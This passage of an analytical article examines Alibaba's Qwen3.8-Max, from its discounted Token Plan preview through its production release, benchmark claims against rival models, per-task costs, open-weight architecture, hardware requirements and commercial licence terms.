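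A developer could therefore ask an agent in Claude Code to repair a program, even if the agent then called the model dozens of times by itself, but couldn't use a script to send the model 10,000 customer emails overnight. Samiadjie recommended the night discount for evaluations and dataset generation, but readers who followed that advice on Token Plan would have broken the terms if they automated the work.

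Alibaba was also still changing the model. A company that needs stable behaviour usually picks a dated version. Alibaba Cloud's *Model inference pricing* lists one, qwen3.7-max-2026-05-17, for the previous flagship, but Maren found no equivalent for the preview. If a prompt stopped working, a developer couldn't go back to the earlier version or easily tell whether Alibaba had changed the model.

Capacity was limited too. On 3 August, Adi found the Lite plan marked temporarily sold out, with new places released each day at 9:30. According to the November FAQ, requests on the Personal Edition may queue at busy times, while those on the Team Edition do not.

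### Customers' code and prompts

A coding agent may send large parts of a company's source code to the model, so the data rules matter as much as the price. The data rules differ sharply between the two editions.

The Team Edition offered the stronger protection. In June, Qwen Cloud told its customers that it did not use their conversations to train models. The November version of Alibaba Cloud's *Overview* of the Chinese Team Edition makes the same commitment. Under the international edition, Alibaba could process requests anywhere in the world, so prompts and answers would cross borders, and the customer was responsible for checking that this was legal. A European company handling personal data, for instance, would have needed legal advice before its first test.

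Personal subscribers give Alibaba much more. Under the November terms, it uses both what they send and what the model produces to improve the service and its models. If a customer stops using the plan, this permission ends for future data but not for data already covered. If the same clause applied in July, people on the cheapest plans were paying for access while also supplying Alibaba with real coding sessions as it was still developing the model. This may be partly why their credits cost less.

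Qoder's promotion pages do not cover data use, so customers had to check the product's general terms before opening a private codebase in it.

### Four kinds of developer

For someone working alone on code that wasn't confidential, the preview was a bargain. During the day, a Lite subscriber's 2,500 weekly credits went as far as 25,000 would at the standard rate, and at night they went as far as 125,000. The main risk was getting used to a price that would soon end. Samiadjie advised experimenting at the discounted rate but making forecasts at the full rate.

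A company choosing a supplier could learn something useful from the preview, but not enough to sign a contract. Maren suggested running 20 to 30 typical tasks and dividing the credits used by the number of tasks that succeeded. This is a better measure than the average cost per task because failed attempts cost money too. If 25 tasks in Qoder used 400 credits during the day and 20 succeeded, each success cost 20 credits. At the standard rate, each success would have cost 200 credits, or somewhat less if some of the work was already charged at regular rates.

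Such a test showed whether the company's own programmers would benefit from the model, but not what the model would cost in a product. Maren recommended keeping Qwen3.7-Max in production and using the preview only for evaluation. That was sound advice, since the older model had published prices and documented versions.

The preview was least suitable for researchers. Token Plan's terms didn't allow scripted testing, which is how testers normally run benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks. Researchers who ran a smaller test by hand had no fixed model version to cite in a paper. Private test questions were also at risk on the Personal Edition, because if Alibaba trained on them, a later Qwen model's scores could be inflated.

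Teams that planned to run the weights themselves could use the preview to judge whether the model was worth waiting for. They could also prepare their tools, because much of the software for running open models accepts requests in OpenAI's format. Switching from Alibaba's servers to their own might then require little more than a new address, key and model name. But a hosted preview couldn't show how fast the model would run on their hardware, and the released version might be different.

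### The production model of 3 August

Alibaba replaced the preview with a production model, qwen3.8-max, on 3 August. The change took effect on Qoder at 10:00 (UTC+8), when the preview discount ended. It was still the evening of 2 August in the United States, which is probably why Adi gives that date.

Qwen3.8-Max was no longer a preview after its launch, but some pages kept using the preview name, which made its status unclear. For *Qwen3.8 Max Released*, Jacey (2026) checked Qwen Cloud's release log, which lists qwen3.8-max as the production model from 3 August. The name qwen3.8-max-preview belonged to the earlier Token Plan version. Some of the confusion came from resellers such as EvoLink, which published Jacey's article and still had "preview" in the web address of its instructions for the production model.

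For the first time, developers could pay for Qwen3.8-Max by the token. Alibaba charged $2 per million input tokens, $0.25 per million cached input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, according to Yotta Labs' *Qwen 3.8 API Access* (2026). The prices were the same for prompts of any length up to the full one million tokens.

Qwen3.8-Max was 20% cheaper than Qwen3.7-Max for new input and for output. The saving was smaller in long agent sessions, which reuse a lot of earlier text, because cached input cost $0.25 per million tokens for both models, as *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* records. A session with one million new input tokens, four million cached tokens and 100,000 output tokens would cost $3.60 on the new model and $4.25 on the old one, a saving of 15%. Kimi K3 cost considerably more per token, at $3 per million for input and $15 per million for output, but not necessarily more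 per finished task.

The API removed the preview's main restriction by letting companies call the model from their own applications. Adi lists batch processing and fine-tuning (further training on a customer's own examples) among its features, and Jacey notes that it officially supported structured output, which makes answers follow a format that other software can read. Each customer could send up to 15,000 requests and two million tokens a minute, so two prompts that filled the context window would use up the minute's token allowance.

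Subscribers, meanwhile, needed many more credits for each task. Qoder (2026) returned the daytime multiplier to 0.5 and set the night multiplier at 0.25 in its terms for the production model. The task in the earlier example went from 5 credits to 50 by day and from 1 to 25 at night. The increase was tenfold for someone working office hours in Beijing and 25-fold for someone working them in San Francisco.

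Qoder softened the change with free calls, in an offer that also marked its first anniversary. Users could claim 800 calls to Qwen3.8-Max if they were new or had held a paid plan at any time between 3 July and 2 August. Everyone who had paid for Qoder to try the preview therefore qualified. Anyone who placed an order by 3 September could claim another 2,000 calls.

Qoder estimated that a typical task took about ten calls, so 800 calls would cover about 80 tasks and 2,000 would cover about 200. It used up the free calls before charging credits. Customers had to claim the free calls in the app and use them by 30 September. Those on Teams plans were not eligible.

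## How the claim to second place fared

For two weeks, outsiders could hardly check Alibaba's claim that Qwen3.8 was second only to Fable 5. They had access only to the hosted preview, which Alibaba was still changing, and Token Plan's terms prohibited the scripted runs that most benchmarks need. Alibaba published its own results with the production model on 3 August, and independent testers soon published theirs. Anthropic had released a stronger model in the meantime, so the August rankings don't directly test the July claim.

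### Small tests of the preview

ByteFuture, which resells access to AI models through a service called Token Station, ran a small comparison during the preview. Alibaba sold the preview only by subscription, but Token Station's customers could use it through an API. ByteFuture's *First look* describes three tasks that the company gave to the preview, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. One was a common interview exercise, calculating how much rainwater collects between bars of different heights. Another was to repair a function with a missing line. The last was to find the probability (3/11) that three balls drawn from a bag of three red, four blue and five green are all different colours. ByteFuture ran the code and checked the answers automatically.

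| Task | Qwen3.8-Max-Preview | Kimi K3 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainwater | Correct, 7.6 s | Correct, 12.5 s | Correct, 5.3 s |
| Probability | Correct, 7.3 s | Correct, 13.8 s | Correct, 13.5 s |
| Repair | Correct, 8.0 s | Correct, 31.5 s | Correct, 4.2 s |

ByteFuture acknowledged that a test every model passes can't rank the models. Even on harder problems, three correct answers would be weak evidence, because a model that solves half of such problems would still get all three right one time in eight. The response times come from single requests and partly reflect how busy each provider's servers were.

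Developers could use a test like this to confirm that the preview worked with their tools and to try it on a few of their own jobs. The results applied only to the version Alibaba was serving that day. The tasks were also too short to show how many steps the production model would take over a long job, which later proved expensive. The preview wrote only 142 to 165 tokens of reasoning on each task.

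### Alibaba's results of 3 August

Alibaba's launch table has 31 rows and compares Qwen3.8-Max with Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen3.7-Max. Qwen later put the same table on the download page for the weights. Twelve rows cover coding. In SWE-bench Pro, for instance, a model changes real software to fix a bug or add a feature, and in PaperBench it writes the code to reproduce a machine-learning paper. Nine cover other work with tools, such as WideSearch, in which the model gathers many separate facts from the web. The remaining ten mostly test knowledge, reasoning and how well a model handles long texts. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, and IFBench measures how well a model follows precise instructions about its answer.

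The launch post also had a second table, with 55 rows on images, documents and video. The browser company Tabbit reproduces the post in Tabbit's *Qwen3.8 Max* (2026), and its copy of the first table matches Qwen's. Counting both tables row by row gives this result:

| Table and rival | Qwen3.8-Max ahead | Tied or mixed | Behind | Rival's score missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text and coding: Fable 5 | 7 | 2 | 17 | 5 |
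| Text and coding: GPT-5.6 Sol | 13 | 1 | 14 | 3 |
| Text and coding: Opus 4.8 | 20 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Vision: Fable 5 | 34 | 2 | 14 | 5 |
| Vision: GPT-5.6 Sol | 45 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Vision: Opus 4.8 | 51 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

A mixed row has two scores that don't both favour the same model. On Agents' Last Exam, for example, Qwen3.8-Max and Opus 4.8 passed the same share of tasks, but Qwen3.8-Max had the higher overall score.

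On text and coding, Alibaba's own figures put Qwen3.8-Max clearly behind Fable 5, as the July claim had allowed. Second place would also require a clear lead over GPT-5.6 Sol, which the figures don't show. The largest deficits against Fable 5 were in software engineering, at 15.3 points on FrontierSWE, 13.4 on DeepSWE 1.1 and 12.3 on SWE-bench Pro. On several tests of office work, Qwen3.8-Max and Fable 5 were within about a point of each other.

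李's report had limited the July claim to coding. In the coding rows alone, Qwen3.8-Max does slightly better against GPT-5.6 Sol, with six wins and four losses. But it only breaks even with Opus 4.8, at six wins each, and loses to Fable 5 by eight to three.

Qwen3.8-Max does much better on vision, where it beats even Fable 5 on most rows, sometimes by a wide margin. On CountQA, which tests counting objects in pictures, it scores 82.4 to Fable 5's 63.1. Fable 5 still leads where a model has to act on what it sees, such as operating a phone or rebuilding a website from pictures. It wins nine of the twelve rows on visual agents and coding.

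Whatever its rank among rivals, Qwen3.8-Max was a large improvement on Qwen3.7-Max, the model Alibaba's customers had been using. It beat the older model on all 31 rows of the text and coding table, and scored 56.6 on DeepSWE 1.1, up from 21.6.

### In-house tests, harnesses and missing rivals

Five of the 31 text and coding rows come from benchmarks that Alibaba built itself: QwenSWEBench, QwenQoderBench, QwenReactBench, QwenSVGBench and CoWorkBench. Alibaba could choose tasks that suit its model or train towards them, and outsiders can't easily check, though a company may also have good reasons to write its own tests, such as matching what its customers do. The near-tie with GPT-5.6 Sol depends on these five rows. Without them, the count changes from 13 wins and 14 losses to nine wins and 13 losses. Against Fable 5, the count becomes six wins and 13 losses.

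Differences in harness affect other rows. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Alibaba ran Qwen3.8-Max in Claude Code with a five-hour limit and averaged ten attempts. For its rivals it used the best published scores, which came from other harnesses. Alibaba lists Fable 5 at 84.6, two points below Qwen3.8-Max, but Moonshot's model card for Kimi K3 lists Fable 5 at 88.0, which would put it ahead. On WideSearch, Qwen3.8-Max beat Fable 5 by 0.7 points, a gap that could easily come from the harness, since Qwen3.8-Max ran in Alibaba's own Qwen-Agent and the outside models ran in Claude Code.

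That leaves four wins over Fable 5 on outside tests with no stated difference in harness: PaperBench, IFBench and two tests of professional work, PLawBench in law and PRBench-Finance. The IFBench result is the most convincing. Qwen3.8-Max scored 82.8 against Fable 5's 63.5, though Qwen3.7-Max had already scored 79.1. AI models graded some of the other tests, including PaperBench, judged by Claude Opus 4.6, and PLawBench, judged by a Gemini model.

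Alibaba used its own corrected version of SWE-bench Pro, as it had for Qwen3.7-Max, so Qwen3.8-Max's score of 67.7 isn't comparable with scores published elsewhere. Alibaba also corrected a few answers in two of the vision tests, MathVision and CharXiv. On MathVision, it gave Qwen3.8-Max one fixed prompt but reported the better of two runs for each rival, which favoured the rivals.

Alibaba notes that Fable 5's scores may include "fallbacks". ARY News' *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5 with new Opus safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic sends questions on certain sensitive topics to Opus 4.8, a weaker model. Some of the results may therefore partly measure Opus 4.8, which makes them a less exact test of Fable 5 itself, though still a fair test of what its customers get.

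The most serious omission is Kimi K3, whose weights had been public for a week. On DeepSWE, where both companies' tables give the same scores for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3.8-Max scored 56.6 and K3 scored 67.5, although Alibaba tried two harnesses and kept the better score. Each company ran its own model, so the 11-point difference is approximate, but it is too large to ignore in a claim to second place.

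### The long demonstrations

Alibaba also described several jobs that Qwen3.8-Max did alone over hours or days. In the longest, the model spent about 16 days building a command-line tool, oh-my-cli. The model turned requests into tasks, wrote and tested code, and merged the changes that passed. By 30 July it had made 265 commits (saved sets of changes). The record is public on GitHub, so developers can examine this work more closely than a benchmark score.

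In another run, Qwen3.8-Max received a set of GPUs and a paper on choosing training data, but no code. According to the launch post, it reproduced the paper's six main findings in about 37 hours, then spent about 88 hours trying 18 ideas for improving the method. The best gained 2.7 points on AIME24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. The reproduction is more impressive than this gain, which is less than one extra problem on average, and picking the best of 18 attempts makes a lucky result more likely.

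Alibaba (2026) said that the model had "outperformed human participants" in a contest on understanding customer-service conversations. The launch post reports that Qwen3.8-Max beat 458 of 526 human teams (87%) across 45 submissions within a 24-hour limit, which means the other 68 teams did at least as well.

Two further cases did compare Qwen3.8-Max with other models. In a chip-design task, it reduced a cryptographic circuit from 8,298 logic gates to 678, the best result among the models tested. In a simulated year of running online shops, it turned 100,000 yuan into 416,252, which was 38% more than the runner-up, GLM 5.2. Alibaba designed that simulation using data from its own shopping sites. These cases are good evidence that the model can keep working usefully for a long time, but they only weakly support a ranking because they include few results from its main rivals. The Decoder's *Alibaba’s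 open-weight Qwen3.8-Max takes on long-horizon AI tasks* noted at launch that nobody had yet independently verified Alibaba's figures.

### Independent results in August

Artificial Analysis first gave Qwen3.8-Max 56 on its Intelligence Index, against 46 for Qwen3.7-Max and 57 for Kimi K3, according to The Decoder's *Qwen3.8 Max catches Claude Opus 4.8 but Kimi K3 still scores higher*. On 6 August, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced some of the AI models that grade answers and updated one of the tests, which raised scores slightly. Later in the month, *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* listed Qwen3.8-Max at 58 and in fifth place. Its other results from August varied a good deal by type of work:

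| Test | Qwen3.8-Max | Place | Some of the models ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | 58 | 5th | Claude Opus 5 (63), Kimi K3 (60) |
| GDPval-AA v2, professional tasks | 1,739 | 3rd | Claude Opus 5 (1,846), Fable 5 (1,743) |
| τ³-Banking, simulated bank customers | 51.3% | 1st | None |
| Arena, text | Not given | 5th | Not given |
| Arena, vision | 1,301 | 2nd | Fable 5 (1,315) |
| Arena, front-end code | 1,667 | 4th | Claude Opus 5 (1,686), Kimi K3 (1,675) |

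The four-digit scores use Elo, a rating system borrowed from chess that ranks models by head-to-head comparisons. On the usual Elo scale, a model that leads by *d* points should win a share of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of its comparisons. Fable 5 leads Qwen3.8-Max by 14 points in the vision ranking, so it should win about 52% of the time, a difference most users would hardly notice.

Artificial Analysis also found that Qwen3.8-Max did worse than its predecessor on two tests. It lost two points on a test of combining information from long texts, The Decoder reported, although Alibaba's table showed gains on both of the long-text tests it included. It lost ten points on AA-Omniscience, which tests factual knowledge and whether a model declines to answer when it lacks that knowledge. The share of correct answers stayed at about 31%, but the hallucination rate, which is the share of the remaining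 questions that the model answers wrongly instead of declining, rose from 23% to 40%. Wrong answers therefore rose from about 16 to about 28 per 100 questions.

### The July claim and the August ranking

Claude Opus 5 led the index in August, but a fair test of Alibaba's July claim has to exclude it because Alibaba couldn't have accounted for it. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5*, reported that the model launched on 24 July, five days after Alibaba made its claim. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, noted that it was top of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard that same day, ahead of Fable 5.

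Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) gives the ranking on 17 July, two days before the announcement. Fable 5 led with 60, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 59, Kimi K3 with 57 and Opus 4.8 with 56. Qwen3.8-Max scored 56 at launch on the same version of the index, so it would have tied with Opus 4.8 for fourth place.

As a general ranking, "second only to Fable 5" was therefore wrong on the best independent evidence. Two models besides Fable 5 were ahead of Qwen3.8-Max, including Alibaba's closest Chinese competitor, though Qwen3.8-Max was only three points behind second place. The score of 56 is for the production model, but the July preview is unlikely to have been better, since Alibaba had spent two more weeks working on the production model.

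The claim held up for some kinds of work. Qwen3.8-Max was second only to Fable 5 in Arena's vision ranking, even with Opus 5 included. With Opus 5 excluded, it was also second to Fable 5 on GDPval-AA, by four points. Alibaba's own table and users' votes would both have supported a claim to second place in vision.

Even Fable 5's lead was doubtful in coding. On 17 July, GPT-5.6 Sol led Artificial Analysis' separate ranking of coding agents with a score of 80, ahead of Fable 5 at 77. By 3 August, Alibaba had replaced the general claim in its announcement with the model's Arena rankings: fifth for text, second for vision and fourth for front-end code.

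### Cheaper tokens, more expensive tasks

Alibaba cut the price of new input and output tokens by 20% from Qwen3.7-Max to Qwen3.8-Max, but the average cost of a task on the Intelligence Index rose from $0.54 to $1.13. The cost rose because token use increased by far more than the 25% that would have offset the price cut.

Much of the increase came from the number of steps. The Decoder reported that on GDPval-AA, Qwen3.8-Max took 64 steps per task, compared with 14 for Qwen3.7-Max, and used 15 times as many input tokens. Input grows faster than the number of steps because the harness sends the whole conversation back to the model at each step. If every step adds *k* tokens, a task of *n* steps needs about *k* × *n*(*n* + 1) / 2 input tokens.

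If each step adds 2,000 tokens, 14 steps require 210,000 input tokens and 64 steps require 4.16 million, about 20 times as many. Caching narrows the difference in cost because most of that input is repeated text, which costs $0.25 per million tokens instead of $2. At Qwen3.8-Max's prices, the input would still cost about $0.10 for 14 steps and $1.26 for 64. The Decoder reports that the price of cached input halved from $0.50, but DeepLearning.AI's article on Qwen3.7-Max had already listed it at $0.25. Whichever earlier price is right, the change would not have offset the longer runs.

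Token prices can be misleading. Kimi K3 charges more per token than Qwen3.8-Max, but it cost $0.86 per task, about a quarter less, and scored two points higher. Opus 4.8 scored 57 and cost $2.03 per task, so on these figures a company could still save a lot by choosing Qwen3.8-Max over Opus 4.8.

The extra steps did bring better work. Qwen3.8-Max gained 468 Elo points over Qwen3.7-Max on GDPval-AA, which means judges should prefer its work about 94% of the time. That may well be worth twice the price for a difficult report or a large programming job, but it probably isn't for routine work that Qwen3.7-Max already did well. Developers could also lower the reasoning effort from its default, the highest of three levels, at the risk of weaker answers.

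These costs are averages over the index's tasks, and a company's work may be quite different. Artificial Analysis also revised its method on 30 July, which raised its estimates slightly, so the August costs are best compared with one another. Preview users who had measured their credits per successful task could predict their bills better than those who looked only at the new token prices.

### After August

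In September, Alibaba released an updated snapshot, Qwen3.8-Max-0902, after further training on coding and office tasks. According to TechNode, Alibaba said the model's Arena rating for front-end code had risen by 22 points to 1,691, which put it first. This was a better position than the model had held at launch, but the ranking covers one type of work and is based on users' votes.

Qwen3.8-Max fell back on the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis was changing the index's tests quickly, partly because they were becoming too easy for models. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond because the best models were already close to the maximum score. All five models in Alibaba's table had scored between 92.0 and 94.1 on it. The same update raised the weight of tests with private questions or answers from 20% to 40%, because developers have more difficulty training models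 for such tests.

Later that month, Artificial Analysis reported that the downloadable version of Qwen3.8-Max scored 40 under version 4.3. Fable 5 scored 50, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 47, and two newer models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, tied for the lead with 53. Qwen3.8-Max's gap to Fable 5 had grown from four points at launch to ten. One possible reason is that it had done better on public tests than on tasks its developers couldn't see. But the new tests were also harder, and the downloadable version can't read images. In GDP.pdf, a test on long documents, Artificial Analysis gives models with vision both the page images and the text, and gives other models only the text. The scores don't show how much each of these factors contributed to the wider gap.

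In October, version 5.0 of the index removed GDPval-AA. τ³-Banking had been removed in September. Qwen3.8-Max had achieved its two best results from Artificial Analysis on these two tests. None of the nine tests behind its score of 58 remains in the same form, though revised versions or successors of four are still in use. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, warns that scores from different versions may reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models.

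That warning applies to the latest figure. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 Max (0902)* gives the September snapshot a score of 34 on version 5.0.2, against a median of 44 for comparable models. The drop from 58 doesn't mean that the model got worse, but it does rank low among current models. Even Muse Ember, a cheap model that Meta released in November, scored 36 on a nearly identical version of the index.

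The cost problem has grown with the longer tasks. The snapshot now costs $10.03 per task and takes about 43 minutes, against a median of under 12 minutes. It used 14.6 billion input tokens and 151 million output tokens to complete the index, a ratio of almost 100 to 1, so the price of output hardly affects the total cost. Artificial Analysis now marks the snapshot as deprecated and recommends Alibaba's newer Qwen4-Max.

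## The weights and the licence, August 2026

Alibaba released the weights on 12 August 2026, 24 days after promising them "soon". For the first time, developers could run a Max-class Qwen model without Alibaba's servers. But the download, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, lacks several features of the hosted Qwen3.8-Max, and large companies that want to sell access to it need Alibaba's permission.

Qwen's GitHub page gives release dates of 12 August for the large model's weights and 14 August for those of a much smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B. vLLM (2026), the team behind the serving program of that name, announced support for the large model on 12 August. 华尔街见闻's *2.4T参数，Qwen 3.8模型开源，国产超大模型架构走向趋同*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, gives 13 August, probably because it was already past midnight in China. News18a's *Alibaba Cloud Open-Sources Qwen3.8-2.4T Model Weights* (2026) is time-stamped 00:22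 that day. Vercel's *Qwen3.8 2.4T A95B*, a cloud company's product page, gives 3 August, but that is when Alibaba launched the hosted model.

Alibaba did not set a deadline for publishing the weights until 3 August, when it said it would release them the following week, according to Zhang (2026), in *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models, lowering costs for global developers*. It kept its promise, which it had not done with Qwen2.5-Max.

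Moonshot had taken only 11 days with Kimi K3, although it first had to write new code for vLLM. Qwen3.8 has the same architecture as Qwen3.5, so vLLM could run it from the first day. Its team did work on faster code with the chipmakers NVIDIA and AMD, and the hosting companies DigitalOcean and Together AI helped with early testing. But Alibaba was still changing the preview for 15 of the 24 days, which probably explains more of the wait.

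### Experts and attention

The weights came with most of the technical details that Alibaba had left out in July. According to Qwen's model card, each token passes through 92 layers. Every layer has an attention part, which draws on the earlier text, and 512 experts. A small network called a router picks 10 experts for each token, and one shared expert always runs.

The dimensions on the card show where the 95 billion active parameters come from. An expert of the usual design has three matrices of 8,192 by 2,048 numbers, or about 50 million parameters. The experts in all 92 layers total about 2.37 trillion parameters, which is almost the whole model. Each token uses 11 experts per layer, or about 51 billion parameters across all layers. The other 44 billion or so are mostly in the attention parts, which run for every token. An estimate based only on the share of experts used would therefore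 have missed almost half the computation, as it did with Kimi K3.

Three of every four layers use Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention, and the fourth uses full attention. The linear layers keep only a fixed-size summary of the text, so only the 23 full-attention layers, out of 92, need more memory as the text gets longer.

Each full-attention layer stores 2,048 numbers per token: four sets of 256 for what the model calls keys, and four for values. At two bytes per number, the 23 layers need 92 KB per token. If all 92 layers used full attention, they would need 368 KB, which is the figure that ApXML's *Qwen3.8 2.4T A95B* wrongly lists for the model. For a single request, the saving looks like this:

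| Length of text | Qwen3.8's design | Full attention in every layer |
|---|---|---|
| 262,144 tokens | 25 GB | 99 GB |
| 1,010,000 tokens | 95 GB | 381 GB |

The linear layers add less than 1 GB at any length, but total memory still grows with length, at about a quarter of the rate. NVIDIA claims the design keeps memory "bounded" up to a million tokens, which is true only of the linear layers.

Long inputs also reduce how many requests one server can handle at once. In vLLM's guide to running the model, *Qwen3.8 2.4T A95B*, the server had room for 25 simultaneous requests with a limit of 262,144 tokens per request, and 506 with a limit of 9,240.

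Kimi K3 has almost the same mix of layers as Qwen3.8, with 69 using linear attention and 24 using full attention. 华尔街见闻 concludes that the largest Chinese models are converging on one design. K3 is more experimental because it also changes how information passes between layers, while Qwen3.8 mostly enlarges a design that Alibaba had already tested in Qwen3.5.

Alibaba did not disclose the training data or the model's knowledge cutoff, and by late August it had not published a technical report, as *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* notes. Moonshot had published one for K3. Alibaba was already secretive about its data before Qwen3.8, when Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report* gave it zeros for disclosing its sources of licensed data and what it paid for them. Without the training data, developers can run and modify the model, but they can't reproduce it or check whether it was trained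 on benchmark questions.

### What the download leaves out

API customers get more than people who download the weights. Qwen describes Qwen3.8-Max as the official version of the model "with more features".

| | Hosted Qwen3.8-Max | Downloadable Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Text, images and video | Text only |
| Thinking before the answer | Optional | Always on, at one of three levels |
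| Context window | 1 million tokens by default | 262,144 tokens, extensible to 1,010,000 |
| Official built-in tools | Yes | No |
| Who can change or retire a version | Alibaba | Whoever runs it |

The biggest loss is vision. The files contain no vision weights, as vLLM points out, so users can't switch it on. Vision was also where Qwen3.8-Max came closest to meeting Alibaba's July claim, placing second in Arena's ranking.

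The loss affects coding as well. According to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, Alibaba trained the model to check its own work by looking at the rendered result. The downloaded version can't do this when it builds a web page. A developer could add a similar check with a second model that describes screenshots in words. In Philpax's Hacker News thread *Qwen3.8-2.4T*, one commenter expected somebody to attach the vision component of a Kimi model, with some loss of quality.

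Alibaba had withheld less in February, when it released open Qwen3.5 models that could process images. Reserving features for the cloud has since become common among developers of open models, according to 华尔街见闻, which cites MiniMax's H3 as another example.

Qwen gives the download's maximum context length as 1,010,000 tokens, and vLLM shows which settings to change to reach it, although *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports that the download doesn't support the full million. It is less clear how well the model works at that length. A commenter in Philpax's thread had extended the open Qwen3.5-397B's context window to 600,000 tokens and found it stable only up to about 480,000.

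Simple jobs cost more because the model's thinking can't be turned off. A company sorting thousands of short messages has to generate reasoning for every one, though it can set the effort to low. The downloaded model also lacks Alibaba's hosted tools, which include web search, a code interpreter and web extraction (dsebastien, 2026). This matters least, because the model can still call tools that developers supply.

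The benchmark table on Qwen's download page gives scores only for the hosted Qwen3.8-Max. The text scores probably carry over fairly well to the downloadable weights, since the hosted version is based on the same model. Buyers would still need to run their own tests, particularly for work where the hosted model could use vision.

### Who can run it

The files are slightly larger than simple multiplication suggests (4.8 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, 1.2 terabytes at four bits). Alibaba published the model in two formats, BF16 (two bytes per parameter) and FP8 (one byte). Inferact, a company that works with the vLLM team, compressed it further to four bits. vLLM gives the number of graphics chips (GPUs) each version needs:

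| Version | Published by | Size | NVIDIA B300 chips | NVIDIA H200 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | Alibaba | 4.9 TB | 24 | 48 |
| FP8 | Alibaba | 2.5 TB | 16 | 32 |
| NVFP4 (four bits) | Inferact | 1.45 TB | 8 | 16 |

These numbers leave room for users' requests as well as the weights. The four-bit file is larger than 1.2 terabytes partly because Inferact compressed only selected layers. 华尔街见闻 states that two servers with eight B300 chips each are enough for either of Alibaba's versions. They are enough for FP8, but their combined memory of about 4.3 terabytes is too small for the BF16 weights.

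Compression could make the model worse, so Inferact compared its four-bit version with the FP8 version on two mathematics tests. vLLM reports that the four-bit version scored slightly higher on both, including 92.2% against 87.8% on AIME25. That test has 30 problems and Inferact ran it three times, so the difference is four answers out of 90. The results suggest that compression did little harm to performance on short mathematical work. They don't show how well the compressed model performs on a coding job of several hundred steps, in which small errors can accumulate.

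Kimi K3 was easier to host at first, despite having more parameters, because Moonshot released it with most weights at four bits. Hosts of Qwen3.8 had to use Alibaba's larger FP8 files or rely on a version compressed by an outside company. A commenter in Philpax's thread made the same point on the day of the release.

A company with the right hardware can run the model quickly. Qwen trained it to draft several tokens ahead, which the full model then checks together. Running the four-bit version on eight chips for one user, vLLM measured 304 tokens a second with three drafted tokens per step and 133 without drafting. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports 77.6 tokens a second for Alibaba's hosted model.

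But a server that handles one user at a time wastes most of its capacity. In another vLLM test, a single user got 101 tokens a second, while 128 simultaneous users got 18 each. The total number of tokens processed, including input, rose twentyfold. Running the model in-house therefore makes financial sense mainly for organisations that can keep the machines busy, or for those that can't let their data leave their premises.

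The large model is mostly impractical for hobbyists. One commenter in Philpax's thread estimated that an ordinary computer could read the weights from solid-state drives and produce three or four tokens a minute. At four tokens a minute, a 500-token answer would take over two hours, not counting the compulsory reasoning. Another commenter pointed to a 397-gigabyte version, compressed to about one bit per parameter, that would fit on a very expensive home machine. Others doubted that a model compressed so much would be useful, and nobody in the discussion had benchmark results for it.

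### Outside hosts

Most developers would have to use the open model through a hosting company. DigitalOcean offered it within a day or so of the release, according to a commenter in Philpax's thread. It was also available through OpenRouter by the time of the 27B release. Vercel listed it with a context window of 262,100 tokens, subject to Alibaba Cloud's terms, so Vercel's customers may have been using Alibaba's own servers.

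There is little sign of the price competition that open weights were supposed to bring. ApXML lists the open model at $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, the same prices Alibaba charges for the fuller hosted version. This is weak evidence, because the listing does not name a host and gives the wrong licence. If those prices were typical, customers would choose an outside host for reasons other than price, such as privacy. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* notes that customers can look for a host that keeps none of their data.

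### The Qwen3.8-Max License

Alibaba released the large model under its own Qwen3.8-Max License instead of Apache 2.0. According to 华尔街见闻, the licence allows people to use, copy, modify, fine-tune and host the model, and to sell products derived from it. Large businesses must meet two further conditions.

A company must prominently display the model's name in any commercial product that has more than 100 million monthly users or brings in more than $20 million a month. This condition requires no payment, but it gives Alibaba some publicity. Moonshot used the same thresholds for Kimi K2 in 2025, in a clause that Willison quotes.

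Hosting companies and makers of "AI work assistants" face a much stricter condition. They need a separate licence from Qwen before any commercial use if their group's revenue exceeds $50 million over any 12 consecutive months. According to Forkast's *Open Weights, Closed Revenue Ceiling* (2026), hosting includes any service through which outsiders run or fine-tune the model while the provider keeps control of the inputs or parameters. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* (2026) reports that internal use is exempt, as are certain single-purpose tools and tools unrelated to productivity.

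The threshold apparently counts everything a group earns. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* can be read as counting only the revenue of the product built on Qwen, but 华尔街见闻 refers to group revenue and eWeek to "aggregate revenue". On that reading, the terms would apply to some imaginary companies as follows:

| Company | Use of the model | Must display the name | Needs a separate licence |
|---|---|---|---|
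| Bank with $10 billion in yearly revenue | Coding help for its own staff | No | No |
| Start-up with $8 million | Sells access to the model | No | No |
| Cloud company with $900 million | Sells access, earning $1 million a year from it | No | Yes |
| Software group with $60 million | Sells a coding assistant | No | Yes |
| Game studio with 120 million monthly players | Dialogue for characters | Yes | Probably not |

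The cloud company needs permission even though the model brings in almost nothing. The bank, which may save far more money with it, doesn't.

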